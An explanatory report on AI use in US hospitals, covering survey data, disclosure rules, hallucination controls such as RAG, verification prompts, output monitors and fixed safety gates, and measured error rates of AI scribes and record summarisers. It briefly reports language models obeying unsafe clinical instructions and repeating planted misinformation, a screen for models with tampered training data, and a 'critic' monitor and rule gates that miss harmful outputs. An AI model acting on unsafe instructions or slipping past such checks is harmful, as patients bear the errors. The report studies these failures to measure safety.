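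The AHA survey's published testing figures cover only predictive models, which are no longer the most common kind of AI in hospitals. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed the 2025 AHA survey, which had a 55% response rate, and found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. The most common use of any kind was ambient scribing, at 73% of hospitals. Hospitals also used AI to draft messages to patients (42%), write discharge summaries (34%) and summarise charts for handovers between nurses (33%).

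Use of generative AI tools built into the records software nearly doubled, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Richwine and colleagues describe generative AI use as more than doubling, but they compare the 2024 figure with a 2025 figure of 77% that also includes other tools.

Everson and colleagues found that in 2024, 61% of hospitals that did just one of the three checks on all or most of their predictive models already used generative AI, compared with 40% of hospitals that did all three. The gap between these groups shrank to 12 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for other hospital traits. Hospitals that did none of the checks were the least likely to use generative AI, at 28%, so early adoption was not simply a sign of carelessness. Access to a vendor that offered the tools seems to have mattered more. Nearly half of the hospitals that used Epic's records software had generative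 AI in 2024, compared with about one in seven of those that used Oracle's or Meditech's.

Data on how many hospitals test their generative AI tools should exist. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) has separate questions on whether hospitals had evaluated these tools for accuracy and bias, and whether they monitored them after launch. Richwine and colleagues report who uses generative AI and where the tools come from, but give no results for those questions.

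When the answers appear, they may not show whether hospitals checked text from generative AI for errors. The form's examples of accuracy for predictive models are sensitivity (the share of true cases the model catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly does not flag), but its example for generative AI is the "usefulness of generated text". A drafted note can be useful and still include an allergy that nobody mentioned. A hospital that surveyed its doctors on whether they liked the AI scribe could fairly answer that it had evaluated accuracy, even if nobody had compared any notes with recordings.

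The form has no questions about hallucinations, RAG, automated checks of the finished text, or how often clinicians edit, reject or override the tools' output. The 2026 form from the American Hospital Association (2026) has the same gaps, but it adds AI agents, defined as tools that complete tasks autonomously, and separates out a few specific products in routine use, such as sepsis alerts and software that flags bleeding on head scans. This should at least make it possible to link the testing figures to particular tools.

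The 2026 form also drops a useful question from the 2025 form, on whether the people who use a tool can see information about how its developer built and tested it. It keeps only the question of whether the hospital itself has that information. The information could help a nurse decide whether to dismiss an alert, for instance by showing that the developer had never tested the model on patients like hers.

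### What companies disclose about their products

A hospital that can't test a product has to rely on what the seller discloses. For AI that counts as a medical device, the main public document is the summary the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) releases when it clears the product for sale.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared up to mid-2023. About 95% of the summaries lacked patient demographic information, and nearly half did not describe the study design.

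Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) got a somewhat better result in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which covered 903 devices. About 56% of the devices had a reported clinical performance study. Roughly 29% of those studies reported data for men and women separately, and 23% addressed age groups. That is about one in six of all 903 devices for sex and one in eight for age. The two teams evidently counted different things, but on either count, for most devices, buyers cannot learn from the public summary whether the device works equally well for women and men.

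As with published studies, a company may have subgroup results but leave them out of the summary, and a hospital can't act on results it hasn't seen.

European products don't seem much more transparent. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products certified for sale in the European Union. The median product provided about 29% of the information they looked for, and warnings about use in particular demographic groups were scarce. The sample is too small and narrow to give a reliable estimate for European products overall.

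Device filings also leave out much of what hospitals now use. Most cleared AI devices analyse images, while ambient scribes and chart summarisers generally reach hospitals without FDA clearance and so have no clearance summary. The FDA has not settled how to treat generative AI that does count as a device. As recently as October 2026, the American Hospital Association was sending the agency recommendations on potential frameworks, as AHA News (2026) reported in *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*.

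### Rules that push for disclosure and testing

Hospitals should also get some of this information from the developers of their records software. The federal health IT office certifies records software, and hospitals that don't use certified software face lower Medicare payments. A rule called HTI-1 gave developers of certified software until the start of 2025 to provide users with 31 items of information about each predictive model they supply. These include the model's intended use, how well its training data represent different groups of patients, and the results of any tests of validity and fairness.

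Because of the word "any", a developer can comply with several of the items, including outside testing, by stating that the information isn't available. The rule therefore requires disclosure but not testing. It also applies mainly to models supplied by the records vendor. If a hospital adds another company's model, the records software has to provide a place to record the details, but the rule doesn't require that company to supply them.

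The rule's future is doubtful because in December 2025 the same office proposed removing the label requirement as part of a broad cut in certification rules. Hospitals would need to check whether that change is final before relying on the labels in a purchase. The wider policy has also shifted from caution toward faster adoption. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (2026) responds to a government request for ideas on "accelerating the adoption and use" of AI in clinical care.

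Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act separately bans discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital. A 2024 regulation applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools", from AI models to paper flowcharts. Since May 2025, hospitals themselves have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A federal court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, in a case that was not about AI.

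This rule comes closer than the disclosure rule to requiring bias mitigation, but it has a large gap because the duty to look for problem tools depends on a model's inputs. The spending-based program did not use race as an input. Its bias came from its target, past spending, so a hospital that searched its software for models with a race variable would have missed this well-known biased model. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

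Neither rule can explain much of the rise in testing between 2023 and 2024, because the 2024 survey closed in September, before either deadline. Hospitals may have started early because they knew the rules were coming, but answers to the 2025 survey will be the first real evidence of any effect.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI. Its standards have five parts: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and validating safety performance, and transparency combined with staff training (Garewal, 2026, *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*). To be certified, hospitals must show that they train staff on the AI tools they use. The AHA survey has no question about this training.

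Certification is voluntary and separate from the accreditation that hospitals depend on. The hospitals most likely to apply already have an AI committee and a test environment, so at first certification may mostly recognise existing good practice rather than spread it. An independent hospital with 40 beds and one IT manager has little reason to apply. That would change if the Joint Commission made the standards part of ordinary accreditation, or if insurers began to ask for the certificate.

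## How do hallucination controls work, and how much do they reduce errors in tests?

In most published tests, hallucination controls remove between a quarter and a half of the errors they target. Basu and Huynh (2026) reviewed 44 studies in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* and reported similar ranges for the two most studied methods. In a few experiments, researchers report cuts of around 90%, but on narrow tasks where either they had planted the same kind of error in every case or the software could search a guideline containing the right answer.

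These percentage reductions are hard to interpret without the starting error rate. Halving the rate leaves one answer in five wrong if it started at 40%, but one in a hundred if it started at 2%. Nearly all the tests used prepared cases, so error rates in clinical use may be higher or lower.

### Cautionary prompts

The cheapest control is to add a sentence or two to the model's instructions, such as a warning that the case may contain mistakes. This needs no new software and adds almost nothing to the running cost.

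Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested such a warning in 2025. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a disease or blood test that doesn't exist, and gave them to six LLMs. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), an answer counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. An answer passed if it expressed doubt, flagged the detail or left it out.

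The models hallucinated in 66% of cases on average, and a one-line warning that the input might be inaccurate reduced this to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. A distilled (smaller, cheaper) version of DeepSeek did worst, hallucinating in more than 80% of cases without the warning. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's word choices less varied, made no real difference.

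The reminder reduced average errors by a third, less than the "nearly in half" that one of the researchers describes in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*.

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, a follow-up on GPT-5, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) again inserted one fabricated detail into otherwise standard cases. Without a mitigation prompt, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, a worse result than GPT-4o's. With the prompt, the rate fell to 7.67%, consistent with 23 failures in 300 runs. Newer models may follow instructions more closely and therefore accept the case as given unless warned, but results from two models made by one company can't establish that.

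Every case in both experiments contained a false detail, so a model that questioned everything would get a perfect score. In a real record most details are true, and a tool that queried each unusual diagnosis would soon become tiresome. Patients with rare diseases might suffer most, because a real but obscure syndrome looks a lot like an invented one. Researchers could measure this by running the same warning on cases with real but rare conditions and counting how often the model wrongly doubts them.

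A smaller problem with the scoring is that when a typing error puts a non-existent test into a patient's notes, an answer that silently ignores the test passes, even though it doesn't tell the doctor that the notes are wrong.

Later work from Mount Sinai used more realistic material. The researchers took real discharge summaries and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each, according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026). One told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that they ran more than a million prompts across nine models and found that the models can repeat false claims in realistic hospital notes. This kind of error is probably harder to catch than an invented disease because it contains no unfamiliar term.

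Similar reminders also help when a model is given an unsafe instruction. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a September 2026 experiment in which 20 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) chose between safe and harmful actions in 601 cases. Reminders to verify or escalate a risky request cut harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The relative reduction of 39% is close to the average reduction in the planted-detail test, although this experiment measured whether models obey unsafe instructions rather than whether they invent information.

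Prompts can also tell a model which standard to follow, instead of just urging caution. *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management* (September 2026) tested three fairly recent models on managing abnormal cervical screening results, first with an ordinary clinical prompt and then with a package of prompts directing them to the guidelines. The table gives the share of answers with no unsafe major error.

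| Model | Ordinary prompt | Guideline-directed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 95.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.9% | 75% |

The better prompts helped every model, Gemini 3 Flash the most. But DeepSeek V3.2 with these prompts still did worse than the other two models without them, so a hospital using DeepSeek would have gained more by changing the model than the prompt. The confidence interval for the 100% result extends down to 94%, so the result is compatible with up to six unsafe answers in a hundred.

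A prompt makes good behaviour more likely but can't guarantee it. GPT-5 still went wrong in about one run in 13 after being warned about the exact error it faced.

### Step-by-step reasoning

With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. For a patient with chest pain, it might list the findings, name the possible causes, compare each cause with the findings and then choose one. An LLM bases each word on the text so far, so its conclusion can follow from the written steps instead of from its first association. A reader can also inspect the steps.

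Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested hallucination controls on Med-HALT, a set of questions designed to provoke medical hallucinations. Models that were new at the time, such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, resisted hallucination fairly well without these controls and made moderate but consistent gains with a simple step-by-step prompt. Older models, including ones built for medicine, started lower. Different controls helped different older models, and web search or a different set of instructions helped some of them.

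*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reports later figures from the same project that suggest why reasoning helps. The team attributed more than 64% of hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. This fits their finding that the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.9%, while MedGemma, a model specialised for medicine, scored 61.9%. However, the 64% is a rough figure, because the doctors' close reading covered only 20 published cases and their agreement on what counted as a hallucination was moderate.

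Developers can also write the steps themselves. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, did this for strokes caused by a blocked artery, where doctors have to decide quickly between a clot-dissolving drug, a procedure to pull the clot out, and standard medical treatment. Their system works in three stages:

1. DeepSeek-R1 condenses the patient's notes into a structured summary.
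2. The model under test works through four diagnostic steps, which neurologists, emergency doctors and other specialists had distilled from guidelines.
3. The model picks one of four options: the drug, the procedure, standard treatment, or "not this kind of stroke".

Averaged across the models assessed for safety, the share of cases with at least one hallucination fell from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with an omission fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. The paper calls each stage an "agent", but no stage checks another's work, so these figures are not evidence that using a second model to check the first reduces errors.

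Part of the improvement may come from the last stage. A model that has to choose from a list can't invent a treatment, and a shorter answer has fewer chances for mistakes. But brevity can't be the whole explanation, because shorter answers would normally leave out more, and omissions fell by about as much as hallucinations did.

Reducing hallucinations also didn't make every treatment recommendation correct. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the smaller and mid-sized models in the paper's pooled results, improved from 72.4% to 82.5% correct, so about one in six of its recommendations was still wrong. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier.

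Step-by-step reasoning typically fails when the model reasons correctly from a false premise. For example, if the notes say that a stroke began two hours ago when it really began last night, a model can work through all four steps correctly and still recommend a clot-dissolving drug that the patient should not have. The neat reasoning might even make the recommendation more convincing.

### Retrieval with citations

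On its own, an LLM answers from patterns it learned in training, which may be out of date and don't come with sources. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software splits guidelines or record entries into passages, finds the few closest to the question, and adds them to the prompt with an instruction to cite them. A clinician can then check the answer against the cited passages.

RAG is the most studied control, appearing in 18 of the 44 studies in Basu and Huynh's review. They report that it typically reduces factual errors on medical questions by 30–50%. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (August 2026) reports a much bigger effect. Several models answered questions about clinical guidelines, and hallucinated content fell from 42% without retrieval to 4% with it, as scored by an automated judge.

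The hallucination figure deserves some caution because it comes from a judge that the researchers calibrated against human experts, who were not supposed to know which answers used retrieval but could tell anyway. For this reason, the researchers treat the same judge's accuracy scores only as supporting evidence.

The paper's other measures come directly from the software's logs. The search's top five results included 92% of the relevant material. The share of answers with a citation that led back to a retrieved source rose from 0% without retrieval to between 51% and 89% with it, depending on the model. The 0% is largely inevitable, because a model without retrieval has no retrieved source to cite, so the figures with retrieval matter more. Even with the best model, about one answer in ten had no traceable citation.

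A traceable citation can still fail to support the claim. A reviewer can use the logs to confirm that a passage exists and that the system retrieved it, but has to read the passage to check, for example, that a sentence about children's doses came from a passage about children and not from the adjacent one about adults.

Retrieval can make a small model competitive with a large one. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* summarises a 2025 urology study in which Llama 3 8B with retrieval outperformed Llama 3.3 70B without it, although the larger model has nearly nine times as many parameters. When asked about "Aadhises", a disease the researchers had made up, the system identified it as fake and declined to give an unsupported answer. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one fake disease in a test of 150 questions.

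The main danger with RAG is that the model relies too heavily on the retrieved passages or fails to use them properly. Kim and colleagues found that retrieval can help less when a model struggles to reconcile those passages with what it learned in training. The problem can be severe in tools that read images. MMed-RAG (2024) tested a retrieval system for medical images. Before special training, the model copied the reference text instead of relying on the image 55% of the time and relied too heavily on the text 43% of the time. The training cut these rates to 28% and 8%.

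Patient records also contain mistakes. If a discharge summary includes the cold-milk advice, a retrieval system that finds and repeats it has worked as designed, and its answer comes with a citation. According to one study in Basu and Huynh's review, even correct retrieved material can reinforce a patient's misconception when the question is badly framed.

### A second check on the answer

A checker can review an answer before anyone sees it. In the simplest version, the model reviews its own draft. In Chain-of-Verification, for example, the model writes a draft, tests each statement against the available evidence and then revises. Basu and Huynh report improvements of 20–35% for methods of this kind, along with slower answers and a risk that a mistake in one round carries over into the next.

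If a gap in a model's training leads it to state wrongly that a drug is safe in pregnancy, the same gap will probably lead it to approve that sentence when it reviews its own work. A checker from a different developer should share fewer of these gaps, but it will have been trained on much of the same text.

There is little good evidence on separate checkers in medicine. A 2025 study included in the hallucination scoping review reported a 70% reduction when one LLM judged another's output, but the task was helping students study. The researchers also identified four types of bias in LLM judges.

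*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026), an August preprint by a Duke University team, reports a weaker result for a "critic" built to help decide which clinical outputs needed intervention. Its AUROC was 0.632, below the team's target of 0.70. This means the critic would rank a randomly chosen bad output as riskier than a randomly chosen good one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The team left the critic out of the version they recommend because it added nothing.

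Another option is to compare the text with a knowledge graph, a structured store of facts such as which drugs treat which diseases. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that a screen of this type, built by Alber and colleagues to catch harmful answers from models whose training data had been tampered with, had 91.9% recall and 81.3% precision. It therefore missed about one in 12 harmful answers, and roughly one in five of its warnings was false.

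Precision would probably be worse in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. In a made-up example of 1,000 statements, 20 of them false, a checker with the same recall would catch 18. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the 980 true statements, it would raise 49 false alarms, and only about a quarter of its warnings would be correct. Clinicians who see about three false warnings for every correct one may start to ignore them all.

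### Uncertainty and abstention

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked the same question again. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning, regardless of wording, when the question is repeated many times.

Take the discharge summary in which "MS" stood for mitral stenosis. To find out how certain the model is about the abbreviation, the software does the following:

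1. It asks the model what "MS" means in this patient's notes, and repeats the question until it has ten answers.
2. It groups answers that mean the same thing. "Mitral stenosis" and "a narrowed mitral valve" go into one group. A second language model usually does the sorting, by judging whether each answer implies the other.
3. It works out the share of answers in each group, p.
4. It computes the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which means multiplying each share by its logarithm, adding up the results and reversing the sign.

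Suppose seven answers say mitral stenosis, two say multiple sclerosis and one says morphine sulfate. With natural logarithms, which give the result in units called nats:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

H would be ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten answers had different meanings. It would be zero if all ten agreed, because there would be a single group with p = 1, and ln 1 is zero.

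Semantic entropy cannot catch that last case because it detects only inconsistency. If the model outputs "multiple sclerosis" ten times out of ten, the score is zero whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. Errors that come from a widely repeated myth or a mistake in the notes are likely to be consistent, because the same cause is present each time the model generates an answer.

A higher score also doesn't always mean that the most common answer has less support. The example above scored 0.80 nats even though one answer had a clear majority, while an even split between two meanings scores 0.69. A developer has to choose the threshold by testing it on cases with known answers.

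Basu and Huynh mention one medical test of semantic entropy, by Penny-Dimri and colleagues in women's health, which found that it could identify potential hallucinations before they reached patients. Their review's table of reductions doesn't include the method. They describe it as measuring uncertainty in "token distributions" (tokens are the word fragments an LLM produces), which omits the main idea, that it compares the meanings of answers. A measure based on tokens alone would treat "mitral stenosis" and "a narrowed mitral valve" as disagreement.

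Nordqvist reports that when the researchers in the safety-reminder experiment ran the same case ten times under the same conditions, 80.4% of the groups of ten runs gave the same category of response throughout. Some of the other groups switched between safe and harmful responses. Resampling could flag those groups, but a group that was harmful all ten times would look certain. Lowering the temperature could make this worse by making the responses more consistent without correcting the error.

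Once the software has an uncertainty score, it can decline to answer when the score is above a set threshold, which is called abstention. This lowers the error rate among the remaining answers but also withholds some correct ones. Suppose a model would get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and it abstains on 25, including 12 that it would have got wrong. It then makes eight errors in 75 answers, so its error rate falls from 20% to about 11%, but it also withholds 13 correct answers. Reporting only the 11% makes the tool look better than it is, since a tool could have a 0% error rate by answering one easy question correctly and declining the other 99.

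A simpler way to make models abstain is to instruct them to say "I don't know", which can reduce hallucinations, according to one study of general language tasks in Basu and Huynh's review. According to several other studies in the review, training against hallucination can make models too conservative to be useful. Whether it helps to send the questions a model declines to answer to a clinician depends on how well clinicians catch errors and how many cases they have time for.

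Sampling ten answers also costs roughly ten times as much as generating one, not counting the sorting. One-word answers are easy to compare, but a two-page discharge summary has dozens of claims that the software would have to extract and test separately.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is ordinary code that blocks any output that breaks the rule, however the model produced it. For example, an LLM that suggests insulin doses might have a hard limit of 10 units for any single dose. If the model misreads "6.0" and suggests 60 units, the software blocks the suggestion. The rule gives the same result every time, and a cleverly worded prompt can't override it.

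The limit doesn't stop a wrong dose below it, such as nine units suggested by the model for a frail patient who needs three. It would also block the correct dose for someone who needs 14. A developer could calculate a separate limit for each patient from weight and blood sugar, but the safeguard would then depend on those entries being right, and a weight in pounds recorded as kilograms would more than double the limit.

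The Wu preprint has the most detailed recent test of such rules. Its system puts each output through five "gates". They check that:

- the output has the required format
- the model has stayed within its authority
- nothing required is missing
- the model has used its software tools properly
- the answer is consistent when the case changes in ways that shouldn't matter

If an output fails, the system tries to repair it. If it still fails, one mode sends it to a clinician and shows the user a message deferring the question. In the other mode, no clinician is available.

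The team tested this on five models, with two sets of 200 scenarios. When a clinician was available, at most 6% of the outputs users saw broke a rule, for any model. This low rate is largely to be expected, because the system replaces rule-breaking outputs with a deferral. When blocked and escalated outputs are also counted, the rate ranges from 1.5% to 49.5%, depending on the model.

Without a clinician involved, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules in 0–1.5% of outputs, Gemma 4 in 0.5–2%, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, in 44–50%. Much of that gap arose because the system could repair fewer than 10% of Qwen's failed outputs. Qwen often produced malformed files that the repair stage couldn't read, so many of its violations were formatting faults, and its violation rate doesn't measure how often its medical advice was dangerous.

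The 0% violation rates overstate safety. In a test on 2,935 scenarios based on real encounters at three hospital sites, the gates cut Llama 3.1 70B's violation rate from 24.9% to 0% while still passing 98% of outputs. An emergency doctor reviewed 50 of these cases without knowing what the gates had decided. Of the 30 outputs that had passed, the doctor rated five as potentially harmful, including two at the catastrophic level. All five were errors of clinical reasoning, including a misread lab result and a missed neurological emergency, which the gates have no rules against.

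The test used only one reviewer and 30 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

The same doctor found none of the 20 intercepted outputs harmful but marked all of them as missing critical information, because a message to consult a clinician has no medical content. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations written by doctors, the gates cut Llama 3.1 8B's violation rate to 0% by blocking all but 9.8% of its outputs, which left users with little help.

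### How the methods compare

Basu and Huynh's table labels all their ranges as reductions in hallucinations, but the text of their review shows that the figures measure different things.

| Method | Studies | Range | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 18 | 30–50% | Reduction in factual errors on medical questions |
| Knowledge graphs | 12 | 25–45% | Reduction in hallucinations on specialised questions |
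| Self-checking | 10 | 20–35% | Improvement in factual accuracy |
| Specialised training | 10 | 15–25% | Reduction in hallucinations from one training technique |
| Human review | 7 | 85–95% | Accuracy of the final output |
| Red teaming | 7 | 20–40% | Improvement in detecting hallucinations |

The row on human review matters most because people could easily quote it as proof that clinicians catch nearly every error. The review's abstract reports "up to 95% reductions", but its results section gives 85–95% as overall accuracy, which is a very different claim. If human review raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 95%, errors fall from 20 in 100 to five, a 75% reduction. If the model was already right 90% of the time, reaching 95% cuts errors by only half.

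In red teaming, experts deliberately try to provoke bad answers so that developers can fix the causes. In one such exercise with ChatGPT, 20.1% of responses were inappropriate, and about half of those involved hallucinations. Red teaming doesn't belong in a ranking of controls because finding hallucinations, though useful, doesn't prevent new ones.

Basu and Huynh rated 11 of the 44 studies as high quality, 26 as moderate and seven as low. Common faults were small test sets and a lack of validation in clinical care. Seven of the 44 are themselves systematic reviews, so some experiments may be counted more than once. Most studies gave only a qualitative assessment, so the ranges come from a minority of them. The search ended in April 2025, before the release of GPT-5 and later models.

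RAG is still a reasonable choice. It has the most supporting studies, and the newer guideline benchmark also supports it. But the ranges for RAG (30–50%) and knowledge graphs (25–45%) are too close, and the tests too different, to say which is better.

Counting hallucinations also gives them all equal weight. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that a fabricated citation and a fabricated treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do very different things. They tested five LLMs on 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist, and sorted the responses by severity as well as counting them. The MediHall Score, a scale for medical text that Basu and Huynh describe, also grades errors by severity, giving 0 for an invented or omitted disease, 0.3 for the wrong type of disease, 0.6 for a wrong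 detail such as size or location, and 1 for a correct statement.

Controls could rank differently if errors were weighted by severity instead of simply counted. If fake references were more common than wrong doses, a control that removed 90% of fake references and no wrong doses could remove more errors in total than one that removed half of each, but most hospitals would be better off with the second. Chain-of-Medical-Thought, a method that structures the model's reasoning like a clinician's, has been tested on severe errors and cut catastrophic hallucinations in generated medical reports by 38%.

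Developers can combine methods. In one study in the review, combining retrieval with an extra check on low-confidence answers cut hallucinations by 40–60%. That is about what one would expect, since a 40% cut followed by a 30% cut of the remainder comes to 58%.

Some errors could still get through several controls. The misread "MS" would do so if all ten samples also gave multiple sclerosis. A fixed rule that bars the software from expanding ambiguous abbreviations would prevent this error, but only if someone had anticipated the problem and written the rule.

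## How many errors remain in tools that clinicians already use?

In the most detailed live test of an AI scribe covered here, about one draft note in nine contained a hallucination, and about one in 19 contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. Tools that summarise whole records may do worse, but researchers count their errors in so many ways that it's hard to be sure. Nearly all these figures describe drafts before a clinician has corrected them.

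Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. The range means little unless readers know whether each rate is a share of sentences, documents or answers. The 1.47% almost certainly comes from the Tortus study of drafted notes, which measured the share of sentences with hallucinations.

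### What 1.47% of sentences means for a note

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultation transcripts, mostly of mock primary care visits. GPT-4 wrote the notes, and the team changed the prompt or the workflow between experiments. Fifty doctors, paid £5 a note, compared the resulting 450 notes with the transcripts, and senior clinicians settled disagreements. They found:

- hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), of which 84 were major (able to change diagnosis or management)
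- relevant information missing from the note for 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), of which 286 were major

The paper compares the two percentages directly, which is a mistake because they have different denominators. There were 0.42 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note. Of the hallucinations, 44% were major, compared with 17% of the omissions, so the paper concludes that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of any single error, but major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one, so they were the bigger problem overall.

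The team then graded the major errors with a grid adapted from medical device safety, which combines how often an error occurs with how serious the result could be. Likelihood ranges from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%), and consequences range from minor injury or inconvenience to the death of several patients. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section of the note, which often contains instructions for colleagues or the patient.

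A rate of one sentence in 68 sounds low, but the notes averaged 29 sentences. If every sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a 30-sentence note is:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 0.36, or 36%

The same calculation gives about an 18% chance of at least one major hallucination. For a 100-sentence document, the chance of at least one hallucination of any kind is 77%.

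Errors probably aren't independent, because a muddled consultation or a bad prompt can produce several at once. In one experiment, where the model had to extract a list of facts before writing each note, 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, or 28% of all those found in the study. If errors cluster like this, fewer than 36% of notes would be affected, but each affected note would have more errors.

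The 1.47% figure pools results from good prompts and bad ones that the team rejected, so it isn't the error rate of any product. It also seems to include a batch of notes that clinicians wrote by hand, since 450 is 18 times 25. Of the two best versions, one had one major hallucination in 25 notes and the other had two.

All seven authors worked for Tortus when they wrote the paper, and the baseline prompts came from its product. The paper discloses this employment but declares no competing interests. Paying outside doctors to look for errors was a reasonable precaution, though the company's own clinicians made the final decision on what counted as an error.

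### Scribes in live use

At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They rated 356 of the drafts, all from their own clinics, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*).

| Type of error | Drafts with the error | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
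|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real information wrongly included or misattributed | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Any of these | 32% | 5.3% |

One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly said that the patient had diabetes. If the 5.3% rate held for all 7,545 notes, the scribe produced about 400 drafts with a potentially serious error for 31 doctors in two months.

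The hallucination rate is well below the 36% in the calculation above, but the way it was measured probably explains part of the gap. The doctors judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the survey. Someone checking each sentence against a recording would probably find more hallucinations. The doctors were also volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes they were asked to rate.

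In the 960 notes with editing data, the doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched. Such light editing isn't necessarily careless, since the doctors reported no errors in two-thirds of the drafts they rated. These figures don't measure how often clinicians miss errors.

Other estimates for scribes vary widely. AHRQ cites a finding of errors in 70% of scribe-generated notes, more than twice the Davis figure. But *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, which covers a rollout in one medical group, describes hallucinations and omissions as infrequent, based on clinicians' audits of their own notes. *From authoring to editing*, an October 2026 commentary, notes that most error rates for scribes come from validation studies rather than real-world use.

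Simulated visits are still useful for finding kinds of error that a busy doctor might not report. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found omissions in all six. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that also uses video. On medication histories, it got only 46 of 2,160 data points wrong (2%). In one of those errors, it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

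Scribes can also repeat other people's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two commercial products on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other carried 12. Of the ten errors in interpreting what the patient said, the first scribe repeated eight and the second repeated all ten. A reviewer who compared the note with the interpreter's English would not find these errors. The scribes did better with the clinician's words, probably because the audio also included the clinician's original English.

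### Summaries of the record

Stanford has published results for two tools in live use. ChatEHR is a chat window that loads the patient's record into an LLM. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) used software to split ChatEHR's summaries into individual claims and look for each claim in the record. The other tool drafts an account of the hospital stay for the discharge summary. Stanford (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in which 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit received these drafts by email every morning and could ignore them. The unit had 384 discharges during the pilot, according to epocrates, and the doctors gave safety feedback on 100 summaries. TechTarget reports that feedback.

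An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, a summary tool built into Epic's records software, across seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the preprint's main results. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) tested GPT-4 on the records of 100 real emergency visits, but not in live care.

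| Source | Sample | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 719 summaries | 0.73 per summary, plus 1.60 inaccuracies | Not measured |
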